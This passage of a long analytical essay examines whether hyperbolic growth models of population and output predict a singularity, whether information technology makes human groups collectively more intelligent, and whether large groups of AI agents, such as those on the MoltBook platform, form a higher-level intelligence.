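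The percentage growth rate of population is a(bT − N). Over time the model settles into a state in which population and technology grow at the same percentage rate, with population a little below the ceiling. Population then also grows at the rate cN, so:

dN/dt = cN²

Dividing both sides by −N² gives the rate of change of 1/N, which is −c. So 1/N falls in a straight line, as in any hyperbola. When the population is N, the singular date is 1/(cN) years away.

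For 1650 to 1962, Korotayev's best value of c is 0.051, with N in tens of billions. At that value, a billion people improve technology by about 0.5 percent a year, and 3 billion by about 1.5 percent. The world had 3 billion people in 1960, which puts the singular date about 65 years later, in 2025.

Korotayev explains the square with an example in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*. If population rises from 10 million to 100 million, there are ten times as many inventors, and each has about ten times as much technology to build on. So they add about a hundred times as much new technology each year, which raises the ceiling a hundred times as fast.

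The economist Michael Kremer published a more detailed model of the same loop in 1993 and also tested it without fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the regions with room for more people should have ended up with better technology. By 1500 they were in the expected order, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. There are only four cases, and the regions differed in other ways, but this is more direct evidence for the link between population and invention than a smooth curve is.

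The loop also requires people to share their inventions. If humanity consisted of four isolated populations, together they might produce four times as many inventions as one of them, but each would benefit only from its own. Korotayev therefore reads the good fit as a sign that most of humanity already belonged to one connected "world system" in the first millennium BC. Using the fit as evidence for both the loop and the connections would be circular, but he also has independent evidence for the connections, such as the spread of ironworking from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries.

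A bigger problem is that his "constant" c changes. To fit the period from 10,000 to 500 BC he needs a value of 0.32, about eight times the value that fits 500 BC to 1962. At the earlier value, the population of 100 million in 500 BC would have become infinite by about 190 BC. Korotayev attributes the change to a transformation of the world system in the first millennium BC, when it became much more connected. But on his own account of the loop, better connections should have raised c rather than lowered it.

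### The link that lower birth rates cut

In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) provide data showing where the loop broke. They define surplus as output per person above $440 a year, in 1990 dollars, which they take to be what a population needs to maintain its numbers. Between AD 1 and 1973, world population grew faster when the surplus was larger, with a correlation of 0.96. Better food, sanitation and health care reduced deaths, while births stayed high.

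This relationship disappeared when world output per person reached about $3,000, and above about $3,700 it reversed, with a correlation of −0.95. Death rates were already low by then, so further gains had little effect on them. Social security, family planning and education, especially of women, reduced births. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) adds that families chose to have fewer children when more of them survived.

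Falling birth rates therefore cut the link from better technology to more people. People still invent things that raise output, but population no longer grows towards the ceiling, so the first equation no longer holds, while the second still does. If population stays constant, so does cN, and technology grows exponentially. With 8 billion people and Korotayev's value of c for 1650 to 1962, technology would grow by about 4 percent a year and double every 17 years, with no singular date. If population shrinks, technological growth slows. According to Origo, the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

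Yakovenko expects population to peak much sooner, in 2030, at 8.23 billion. He replaces the straight line of 1/N with a curve that bends away just before it reaches zero. The UN estimates that the world passed 8.23 billion in 2025 and is still adding about 70 million people a year, though he fitted his curve to the World Bank's slightly lower figures. The formula he chose, rather than data on births and deaths, makes the curve symmetrical, so it has population falling as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

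### How far the date moves

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I could have used the population figures up to her own time to predict their date to within 110 years. Yakovenko's results contradict this. He found that population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BC and somewhat faster after that. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700, 1/N (the inverse of population) began to fall about four times as fast, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On this view, the hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2030 describes three centuries of industrial growth rather than all of history. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* likewise finds that von Foerster's formula works best for the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution.

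The date also depends on the exponent. Yakovenko reports that in 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singular years of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He considers these differences too small, given the scatter in the data, to rule out a simple hyperbola. The same scatter makes it hard to choose between the years. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gets a good fit to data from before 2000 with a date near 2040, and *End of the world in 2026?* shows that even 2100 fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

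Extrapolating world output gives dates that have already passed. Korotayev and Malkov fitted curves to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for AD 1 to 1973. The best-fitting curve was a squared hyperbola, in which output is proportional to 1/(t* − t)², where t* is the date when the curve becomes infinite. That date was 23 July 2005. The squared form makes sense in their model because total output is population times output per person, and both grew hyperbolically.

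| Who fitted it | Data | Type of curve | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1 to 1958 | Nearly simple hyperbola | 2026 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population, AD 1 to 1973 | Simple hyperbola | 2014 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population, AD 1 to 1973 | Squared hyperbola | 2065 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BC to 1700 | Exponential turning into a hyperbola | 3130 |
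| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | Exponential turning into a hyperbola | 2030 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Output, AD 1 to 1973 | Simple hyperbola | 1987 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Output, AD 1 to 1973 | Squared hyperbola | 2005 |

All four of Korotayev and Malkov's curves have an R² above 0.995, so this measure hardly helps to choose between dates that are up to 51 years apart. R² can also be high despite very large errors in the distant past, because recent values are so much larger than ancient ones. Their simple hyperbola for population has an R² of 0.9991 but gives 81 million people in AD 1, while Maddison's estimate is 231 million. Their best curve for output gives $4 billion for the same year, while Maddison's estimate is $103 billion. The two curves match the modern rise, but the claim that they describe nearly two thousand years is much weaker than the R² suggests. Korotayev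 and Malkov's simulation of their two-equation model avoids these particular errors because it starts from Maddison's figures for AD 1.

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, Korotayev dates the end of accelerating growth in output to about 1973. The fitted curve requires growth of 6 percent a year in 1973 and 36 percent in 2000, when the world economy grew by 4 to 5 percent.

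### Chance and unreliable data

A smooth growth curve gives a single date, but plagues, wars and lucky discoveries make actual growth uneven. In 2020 the economist David Roodman published a model of world output that includes chance. Random shocks to output affect later growth, so the model produces a range of possible futures. He fitted it to estimates going back to 10,000 BC and got a median singularity date of 2047.

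Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run, and did not expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources to the model, explosive growth could end in a collapse. His method handles random shocks much better than the earlier fits did, but the range it produces is only valid if the growth equation is right and the ancient figures are good enough to estimate it.

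Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned both assumptions in the same year. He argued that population and output figures for most of the period before 1500 are little better than guesses, so they can't be used to tell whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few sudden jumps. He also found that the relationship Kremer had reported between population and its growth rate depended mostly on the speed-up around the Industrial Revolution. If that was a one-off change, it gives no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating.

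Garfinkel's criticism doesn't refute the loop. People may well have invented more when there were more of them, even if we can't tell from the surviving evidence how strong the effect was. But a forecaster needs to know that strength to calculate a date.

### Hanson's growth eras

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed an alternative without a singular date. He described two million years of world output as a sequence of eras, each with its own exponential growth rate. The growth rate rises only when one era gives way to the next.

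| Era | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | None |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson estimated the next era's doubling time by assuming that growth would speed up by a similar factor again. Dividing 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) by 144 gives 16 days, and dividing by 246 gives 9 days. The world economy would then double about every two weeks.

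The doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is questionable because it means growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson's fitted curve combines industrial growth with the slower growth of farming, and the 6.3 years describes only the industrial part. If we use an observed doubling time of about 20 years instead, industry grew only 45 times as fast as farming. A further speed-up of 45 to 246 times would then give a doubling time of one to five months.

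Three eras also provide only two speed-ups, far too few for a reliable forecast. If we treat the logarithms of the two speed-up factors as a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years. The upper end is longer than the 6.3 years Hanson gives for the industrial era, so the two speed-ups don't even establish that the next era would be faster.

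Hanson's timing is just as imprecise. He found that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, and "weakly" suggested that a new era might begin within a century. World output is now roughly a hundred times its level in 1820. Two more doublings, or about 47 years at 3 percent a year, would take it to 400 times. The pattern therefore fits a new era beginning in the middle or second half of this century, but it doesn't show what would start one. The farming and industrial eras each began with a new way of producing things, so a forecaster has to argue separately that AI or a global brain would have a comparable effect.

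Over the long run, Hanson's eras and a hyperbola look similar because doubling times shorten in both, but they differ within an era. Between AD 1 and 1500, a hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise steadily, while Hanson's farming era predicts a constant rate apart from fluctuations. Garfinkel considers the data for this period too poor to decide between them.

### Is growth speeding up now?

World output grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s but has recently grown by about 3 percent a year. A simple hyperbola predicts a rising growth rate, and Hanson's model predicts a constant one within the industrial era, so neither predicts this decline. Slower population growth explains part of it.

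In a 2015 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether information technology was about to cause a lasting acceleration in economic growth. The answer depends largely on whether information can replace other things that people buy and use. If it can, the fastest-growing part of the economy makes up a growing share of the whole, and total growth speeds up. If it can't, computing becomes so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on it, and housing, food and personal care hold total growth back.

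Acceleration should therefore show up as rising productivity growth and a growing share of income and investment going to computing and other capital. Nordhaus found that a few indicators, such as capital's share of income, were moving in this direction, but most were not, and productivity growth wasn't rising. He concluded that the acceleration was "not near". His data ended before language models became useful, so they don't cover AI's effects since then. But growth in world output hasn't clearly risen in that time either.

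### Could AI restore the loop?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case that AI could restart the acceleration. His essay *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argued that slower population growth had "cancelled" the singularity, by which he meant von Foerster's singular date. In the old loop, extra wealth produced more people and therefore more researchers. It no longer does, but AI could turn money into researchers directly.

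Suppose that society spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers, that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to their number, and that output rises in proportion to technology. The percentage growth rate of output is then proportional to output itself, just as the growth rate of population was proportional to population. Output replaces N in dN/dt = cN² and grows hyperbolically, even if people don't have more children.

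This would restore the feedback that lower birth rates broke, but it wouldn't guarantee a date for a singularity. In Korotayev's second equation, better technology makes further progress proportionally easier. If ideas instead become harder to find, growth may still be slower than hyperbolic, as in the equation for AI research feedback. AI researchers would also have to raise productivity in housing, transport, health care and the rest of the economy, or the limits that Nordhaus described would remain.

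Rising investment in AI isn't enough to show that the loop has returned, because investors may be funding it with money earned elsewhere. In a working loop, AI raises output, the extra output pays for more AI research, and that research raises output again. If the loop had returned, productivity would grow faster in industries that use AI, not just in those that sell it, and its growth rate would keep rising as spending on AI research rose.

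The loop would show up only slowly in world output. Suppose growth is 3 percent a year today and rises in proportion to output. It would reach 3.5 percent after five years, 4.3 percent after ten and 6 percent after about 17, and the singular date would be 33 years from now. The rise of half a percentage point in the first five years is small compared with year-to-year fluctuations. World output fell about 3 percent in 2020 and grew about 6 percent in 2021.

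## Does better information technology make human groups more intelligent?

AI could restore the old growth loop just by adding researchers. Heylighen's global brain depends instead on the assumption that people solve problems better together when they can exchange information more easily, and Turchin assumed the same about science. Psychologists have tested the idea on small groups, and economists and sociologists have looked for the effect in the scientific record.

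### A general factor in group performance

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) adapted the logic of IQ tests to groups. They studied 699 people working in groups of two to five, looking for a c-factor, the group counterpart of general intelligence.

In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28. One factor, which they called the c-factor, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18 percent. Each group then played checkers against a computer, and c scores correlated with the results at 0.52. In a second study of 152 groups, the c-factor accounted for 44 percent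 of the variation, but its correlation with scores on the final task, designing a building, was only 0.28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that another predicts, so c predicted 27 percent of the variation in checkers results and 8 percent in design scores.

Over both studies, the average intelligence of a group's members correlated only weakly with c (0.15). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and if everyone spoke about equally often. If the way people talk to each other matters more than how clever they are, better communication tools might make groups more intelligent, a possibility Woolley and colleagues also raised.

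Other psychologists doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that it explained little of the variation in scores on many tasks. They also suspected that some participants had hardly tried, which can produce a general factor by itself. If 5 of 40 groups make little effort and score two standard deviations lower on everything, scores on two otherwise unrelated tasks will correlate at about 0.3, roughly the average that Woolley and colleagues found. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data don't support this explanation.

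Pooling more studies hasn't settled the dispute. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, c. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, about twice as important as individual skill according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But Woolley and Thomas Malone, who had both worked on the 2010 study, co-wrote the paper. *g versus c*, by Rowe, Hattie and Hester, found a weaker link between c and performance. Across 857 groups, c correlated with performance on a separate task at 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), so it predicted about 7 percent of the differences. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06, although earlier reviews of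 group performance in general had found 0.28. Woolley and her collaborators had produced 12 of the 19 samples in *g versus c*, and every independent attempt to reproduce the factor had failed at least in part.

The factor also seems to depend on the task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that it appears when a task has one correct answer but not when the task is open-ended. Deciding what to research or how to govern is open-ended, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a group would handle the problems most important to a global brain. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) has since divided the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

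The evidence on technology is thin. Carnegie Mellon University's summary reports few differences between online and face-to-face groups in what makes them intelligent, but Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. The collective intelligence factor, c, only ranks groups against each other, so experimenters have to change a group's communication links to find out whether better ones make it more intelligent.

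### What links can do for a group and against it

Communication links give people access to what others know and let them divide up work that is too large or varied for one person. They also let people correct each other's mistakes. Suppose 11 people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority will be right 92 percent of the time.

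Copying can destroy this benefit. If five of the 11 see a sixth person's answer and repeat it, those six form a majority and the group is right only 70 percent of the time, no better than one person. If each person has only a 40 percent chance of being right, perhaps because all have read the same misleading article, a majority vote of 11 people answering independently is right only 25 percent of the time, which is worse than a single member.

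In an "efficient" network, information can get from anyone to anyone else in a few steps. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), such networks spread good solutions quickly, but slower ones preserve the variety that people need to find new solutions. Small-world networks, which combine tight local clusters with a few long-distance links, are a compromise found in both human societies and brains. The outcome doesn't depend only on the network's shape. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influential members also depends on how people's first guesses are distributed.

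Overload is a separate problem. If everyone in a group sends five messages a day to each of the others, each member receives 45 a day in a group of 10 and 4,995 in a group of 1,000. In *Not an Ordinary Tipping Point* (2019), the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw argues that technology now changes faster than most people can cope with. He cites a rough calculation by the journalist Thomas Friedman that technology changes substantially every five to six years, while people need up to 15 years to adapt. The worry is plausible, but neither number measures how well an overloaded group solves problems.

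### Experiments that changed the network

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map of a desert for oil. Players could see what the people they were connected to had found, and the experimenters varied who was connected to whom. Connected players did better on average than people searching alone, because news of good sites spread. Efficient networks, which spread news faster, also did better than inefficient ones, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map to favour the inefficient ones.

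Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found that groups built up more knowledge when their members were only partly connected. Each player had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for a virus, starting with six ingredients. Certain mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B, and the best remedies required the third new ingredient from both paths. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, which makes 24 groups of six. In half the groups, everyone saw all the other members' remedies after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies, except during occasional visits between pairs.

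None of the 12 fully connected groups found both ingredients, but 7 of the 12 partly connected groups did. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, because players quickly adopted any successful ingredient. Everyone then followed the same path, and these groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average. The separate pairs progressed more slowly but often took different paths, so visitors had something new to contribute.

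Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between the two experiments to the different kinds of problem they used. On the oil map, a stuck player can jump to any other point. In the remedy game, a group that has followed path A would have to go back to poor remedies to start on path B. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like the remedy game, because inventions build on earlier ones and often combine separate traditions. In real life, though, very small and isolated groups also lose skills, which could not happen in the game, so an intermediate amount of connection is probably best.

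How people use their links also matters. In a model by Barkoczi and Galesic, *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), efficient networks, which spread information faster, perform better if people copy the most common solution among their contacts, and inefficient ones perform better if people copy the most successful contact. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?*, the best network similarly depends on whether problem-solvers copy solutions or work on them together. In the data-science competitions of *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, which involved real technical work, inefficient networks outperformed efficient ones in every trial.

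Heylighen's argument assumes that less friction leads to better coordination. Some friction seems useful, at least for combining inventions, because it gives people time to develop different ideas. A global network could keep that benefit if its members worked in separate communities and exchanged results only occasionally.

### Science, Turchin's own example

Science is a better test of the forecast than experiments in which students play games, because it is large, has lasted for centuries and solves real problems. Natural experiments suggest that connections help scientists. During and after the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries largely lost contact with those in the Central countries. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that scientists who had relied on the best foreign research then published less in leading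 journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work.

Better links can also bring in people who were previously left out. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) studied American universities that joined Bitnet, a 1980s computer network. They estimated that connecting two universities made their engineers about 40 percent more likely to collaborate with each other. Most of the gain went to middle-ranked universities, whose engineers wrote more papers with colleagues at top universities.

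But progress per researcher has fallen sharply. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) divided the growth rate of productivity in the United States by research effort. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold while growth per unit of effort has fallen 41-fold, so productivity grows only about 56 percent as fast as it did then (23/41). They also estimated that sustaining Moore's law now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

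The size of the fall depends on what counts as constant progress. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, rather than the same percentage. If he is right and the yearly amount has stayed the same, progress per unit of effort has still fallen 23-fold, instead of 41-fold.

The 41-fold fall could mean that problems became 41 times harder while scientists' joint ability stayed the same, or that problems became 410 times harder while that ability rose tenfold. The data can't distinguish between these, so they don't show that scientists have become less intelligent as a group. They do show that computers, e-mail and the web haven't raised scientists' ability fast enough to keep up with the difficulty of the problems, a trend that a jump in collective intelligence would have to reverse.

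### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to measure the quality of progress directly. They used a score that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing its sources, which suggests that it replaced them. Suppose that of 10 later papers, six cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its sources, and two cite only the sources. The score is six minus the two that cite both, divided by 10, which is 0.4.

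Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers per year hardly changed, even though scientists were publishing far more papers.

Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to gaps in the database. If the database lacks a paper's list of references, later papers can't be counted as citing that paper's sources. In the example above, all eight papers that cite the paper would seem to cite it alone, and its score would rise from 0.4 to 1. Such gaps are more common in old records, so older papers look more disruptive than they were. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they allow for these papers. Others have pointed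 out that modern papers cite more sources, which also lowers the score. Some decline may be real, but its size is too uncertain to support a claim about scientists' collective intelligence.

There is better evidence that large fields struggle to take in new ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1 percent of papers received 1.5 percent of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 percent when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans think that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers, so a new idea is less likely to be noticed. This resembles the information crisis that Turchin expected, though it has slowed science rather than stopped it.

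### More papers, fewer topics

AI tools could relieve information overload by reading and summarizing for people, but they could also direct everyone to the same topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet research with AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and the scientists doing it engaged 22 percent less with each other's work.

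A likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so researchers move to topics that have it. The 5 percent loss is small. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI earlier, so the tools may not have caused all of the difference in output. The study covers decades of older machine learning as well as chatbots.

The evidence on language models is more mixed. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) estimates that authors who began using the models wrote 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts, depending on their field and background. These authors also cited more varied sources, including more books and less-known papers. But polished prose no longer indicated good research, so reviewers lost one quick way to sort a growing number of manuscripts. Language models can therefore help each author write while making it harder for the whole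 field to find what is worth reading.

### People working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared each human-AI combination with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which is close to the strict test of collective intelligence. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

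| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination failed the strict test. Combinations did better at creating things than at making decisions. For the pair to beat an AI that is better than the person, the person has to know when the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person who is right 80 percent of the time overrules it at random in a fifth of cases, the pair is right 88 percent of the time. As AI improves, more tasks move into the last row of the table, where people make the result worse.

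Most of these experiments predate capable chatbots, but a 2024 trial with GPT-4 produced a similar result. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. The typical doctor scored 76 percent with the chatbot and 74 percent without it, while the chatbot alone scored 92 percent.

Pooling answers from people and AI can improve accuracy. Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models on 2,133 cases (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025). Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. But the doctors and models didn't interact, so the improvement came from pooling their answers and isn't evidence of a new level of organization.

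*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a field experiment in which 776 Procter & Gamble employees developed product ideas, alone or in pairs and with or without AI. Compared with the ideas of people working alone without AI, those from pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better, those from individuals with AI were 0.37 better, and those from pairs with AI were 0.39 better. Adding a human partner therefore gained someone who already had AI only 0.02, so AI mostly replaced the colleague in this experiment. Pairs with AI were, however, more likely to produce one of the very best ideas. If AI replaces colleagues widely, better technology could make individuals more capable while giving them less reason to consult each other.

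Trials with programmers show how quickly such results go out of date. In early 2025, METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they thought they had been 20 percent faster. METR repeated the trial with some of the same developers and estimated in February 2026 that they took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

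When individuals work faster, a group doesn't necessarily finish proportionally more work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If the 180 and 30 percent figures applied to the same projects and AI sped up only the coding, coding would have been about 36 percent of the work behind a release, because speeding up that share 2.8-fold makes the whole job 1.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than 56 percent unless testing, design and decisions also got faster.

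More software releases may not mean better software. Users have limited time, so ten similar apps may solve no more problems than one. Downloads are only a rough measure of usefulness, but a better one than lines of code.

### Is there a threshold?

Most of this evidence is consistent with gradual gains that depend on the task and on how people use their connections to one another. Some changes did not help the group, and some hurt it. None of the studies found a point at which a little more connection suddenly made a group far more intelligent.

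Most of the experiments could hardly have detected a jump in collective intelligence. Derex and Boyd compared only two levels of connection, too few to distinguish a jump from a smooth curve. An experimenter would have to use much larger groups, increase the number of links in many small steps, and look for a sudden change in what the group can solve.

The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 that in a large random network, a giant cluster appears once people have more than one link each on average. With 0.5 links each, there are only small clusters. With 1.5 links, 58 percent of people belong to a single cluster, and with 3 links 94 percent do. This threshold concerns only who can reach whom, so it doesn't imply that collective intelligence will appear just as abruptly. Humanity also passed it long ago. By 2011, over 99 percent of Facebook's 721 million active users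 belonged to one connected cluster. Any threshold still ahead must involve something else, such as how well people can judge and combine the information they receive.

The strict test, that a group must beat its best member, is also difficult to apply to a whole society. It is too easy to pass on tasks such as building a power grid, which no individual could do alone, while on a mathematical problem a society may do no better than its best mathematician. It would be fairer to compare the same people with and without a particular technology. The break in scientific contacts after 1914 comes close to such a comparison, but it covers only scientists and happened over a century ago.

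Nobody regularly measures how well a society solves problems of constant difficulty. Output per person also reflects machinery, natural resources and trade. Several narrower measurements would help:

- Results of comparable groups on the same kinds of new problems every few years, with and without current tools.
- The share of research that unknowingly repeats earlier work, which Turchin already cited for the 1960s.
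- How long a scientific error stays in use after someone has refuted it.
- How long a proven solution, such as a better treatment, takes to reach most of the people who need it.

The last three measures could use existing records of papers, patents and medical treatment. If information technology is making society more intelligent, duplication and delays should fall even as the amount of knowledge grows. If society crossed a threshold, several of these measures would improve suddenly at about the same time, without an equally sudden increase in money or staff.

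## Do large groups of AI agents form a higher-level intelligence?

AI agents are language models that act in steps and use tools such as a web browser. Groups of them are easier to test than groups of people, because a researcher can copy an agent thousands of times and give a whole group the same computing power as one agent working alone. Such groups could also be the new level of intelligence themselves, if enough agents working together became far more intelligent than any one of them.

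### The case for a plural explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the next intelligence explosion will come from many interacting agents and people rather than from one self-improving machine. They argue that every earlier jump in intelligence created a larger social unit, not a better brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without knowing what the system did for the economy.

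The first step in this history is doubtful. The primate evidence is a correlation between group size and neocortex size, so brains changed along with groups. Human brains are also about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Social life may have driven that growth, but better brains were part of the result.

Even if every earlier jump was social, the next one need not be, because developers can enlarge or copy an AI model directly.

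Evans and colleagues expect hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, to work alongside eight billion people. An agent with a hard problem would copy itself, give the copies subtasks and combine their results. The copies could do the same with their own subtasks. To control so many agents, Evans and colleagues propose institutions with fixed roles. A court works because the roles of judge and jury are defined regardless of who fills them. AI systems in one branch of government could similarly check those in another. The essay contains no new data and relies on the historical argument and one study of how AI models reason.

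Genewein and colleagues are less definite. They treat large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive self-improvement, and think several could operate at once. Agents could become plentiful. If the computing power available to AI, adjusted for more efficient software, keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be ten billion times as large in ten years. For every copy of a model running today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people. They expect the cost of running a given model to fall about fourfold a year even if investment doesn't grow, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

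They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people. A group of agents could reach that level and still fail the strict test of collective intelligence. Suppose 1,000 agents outperform a research institute, but one of them would have done just as well with all the group's computing power. The group would be superintelligent even though its organization added nothing.

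### Voices inside a single model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the study that provides the essay's main evidence, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working at length before they answer, and to ordinary models built from the same bases. Another AI model then searched the working for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. After adjustment for length, questions with answers were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's working than in its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of viewpoint were 21 points more common.

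To find out whether this helps, they strengthened one internal feature of a much smaller model while it solved arithmetic puzzles. The feature is active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise in conversation. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent when they strengthened the feature and fell to 23.8 percent when they weakened it. They also trained small models with rewards only for correct, properly formatted answers, and conversational patterns still became more common. One small model that had first practised on dialogues reached 40 percent accuracy, while the same model trained on monologues stayed at about 18 percent. With another model, the version that had not practised on dialogues eventually caught up.

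These results are good evidence that working in the form of a conversation helps some models reason, but not that several minds are involved. One model writes every line, all the "voices" share the same memory, and no voice has its own score, so nobody can apply the strict test. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, which a single reasoner can do.

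Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the model simulates a group or a mind that imagines one. The essay goes further, saying that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. This claim is too strong, because the experiments that directly changed the structure used much smaller models, on arithmetic puzzles and false headlines.

The finding could even weaken the case for large groups, because separate agents have less to add if one model can already raise objections to its own ideas.

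### Two million agents that rarely reply

Li and colleagues tested MoltBook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. They added agents that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers. The tasks ranged from exam questions at the limit of what AI could do to simple counting.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
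| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 4 questions |
| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Posting the next number in a sequence | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 percent of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent. The whole platform scored 0.19 percent when a single correct comment counted as success, and 0.14 percent when the discussion as a whole had to reach the correct answer.

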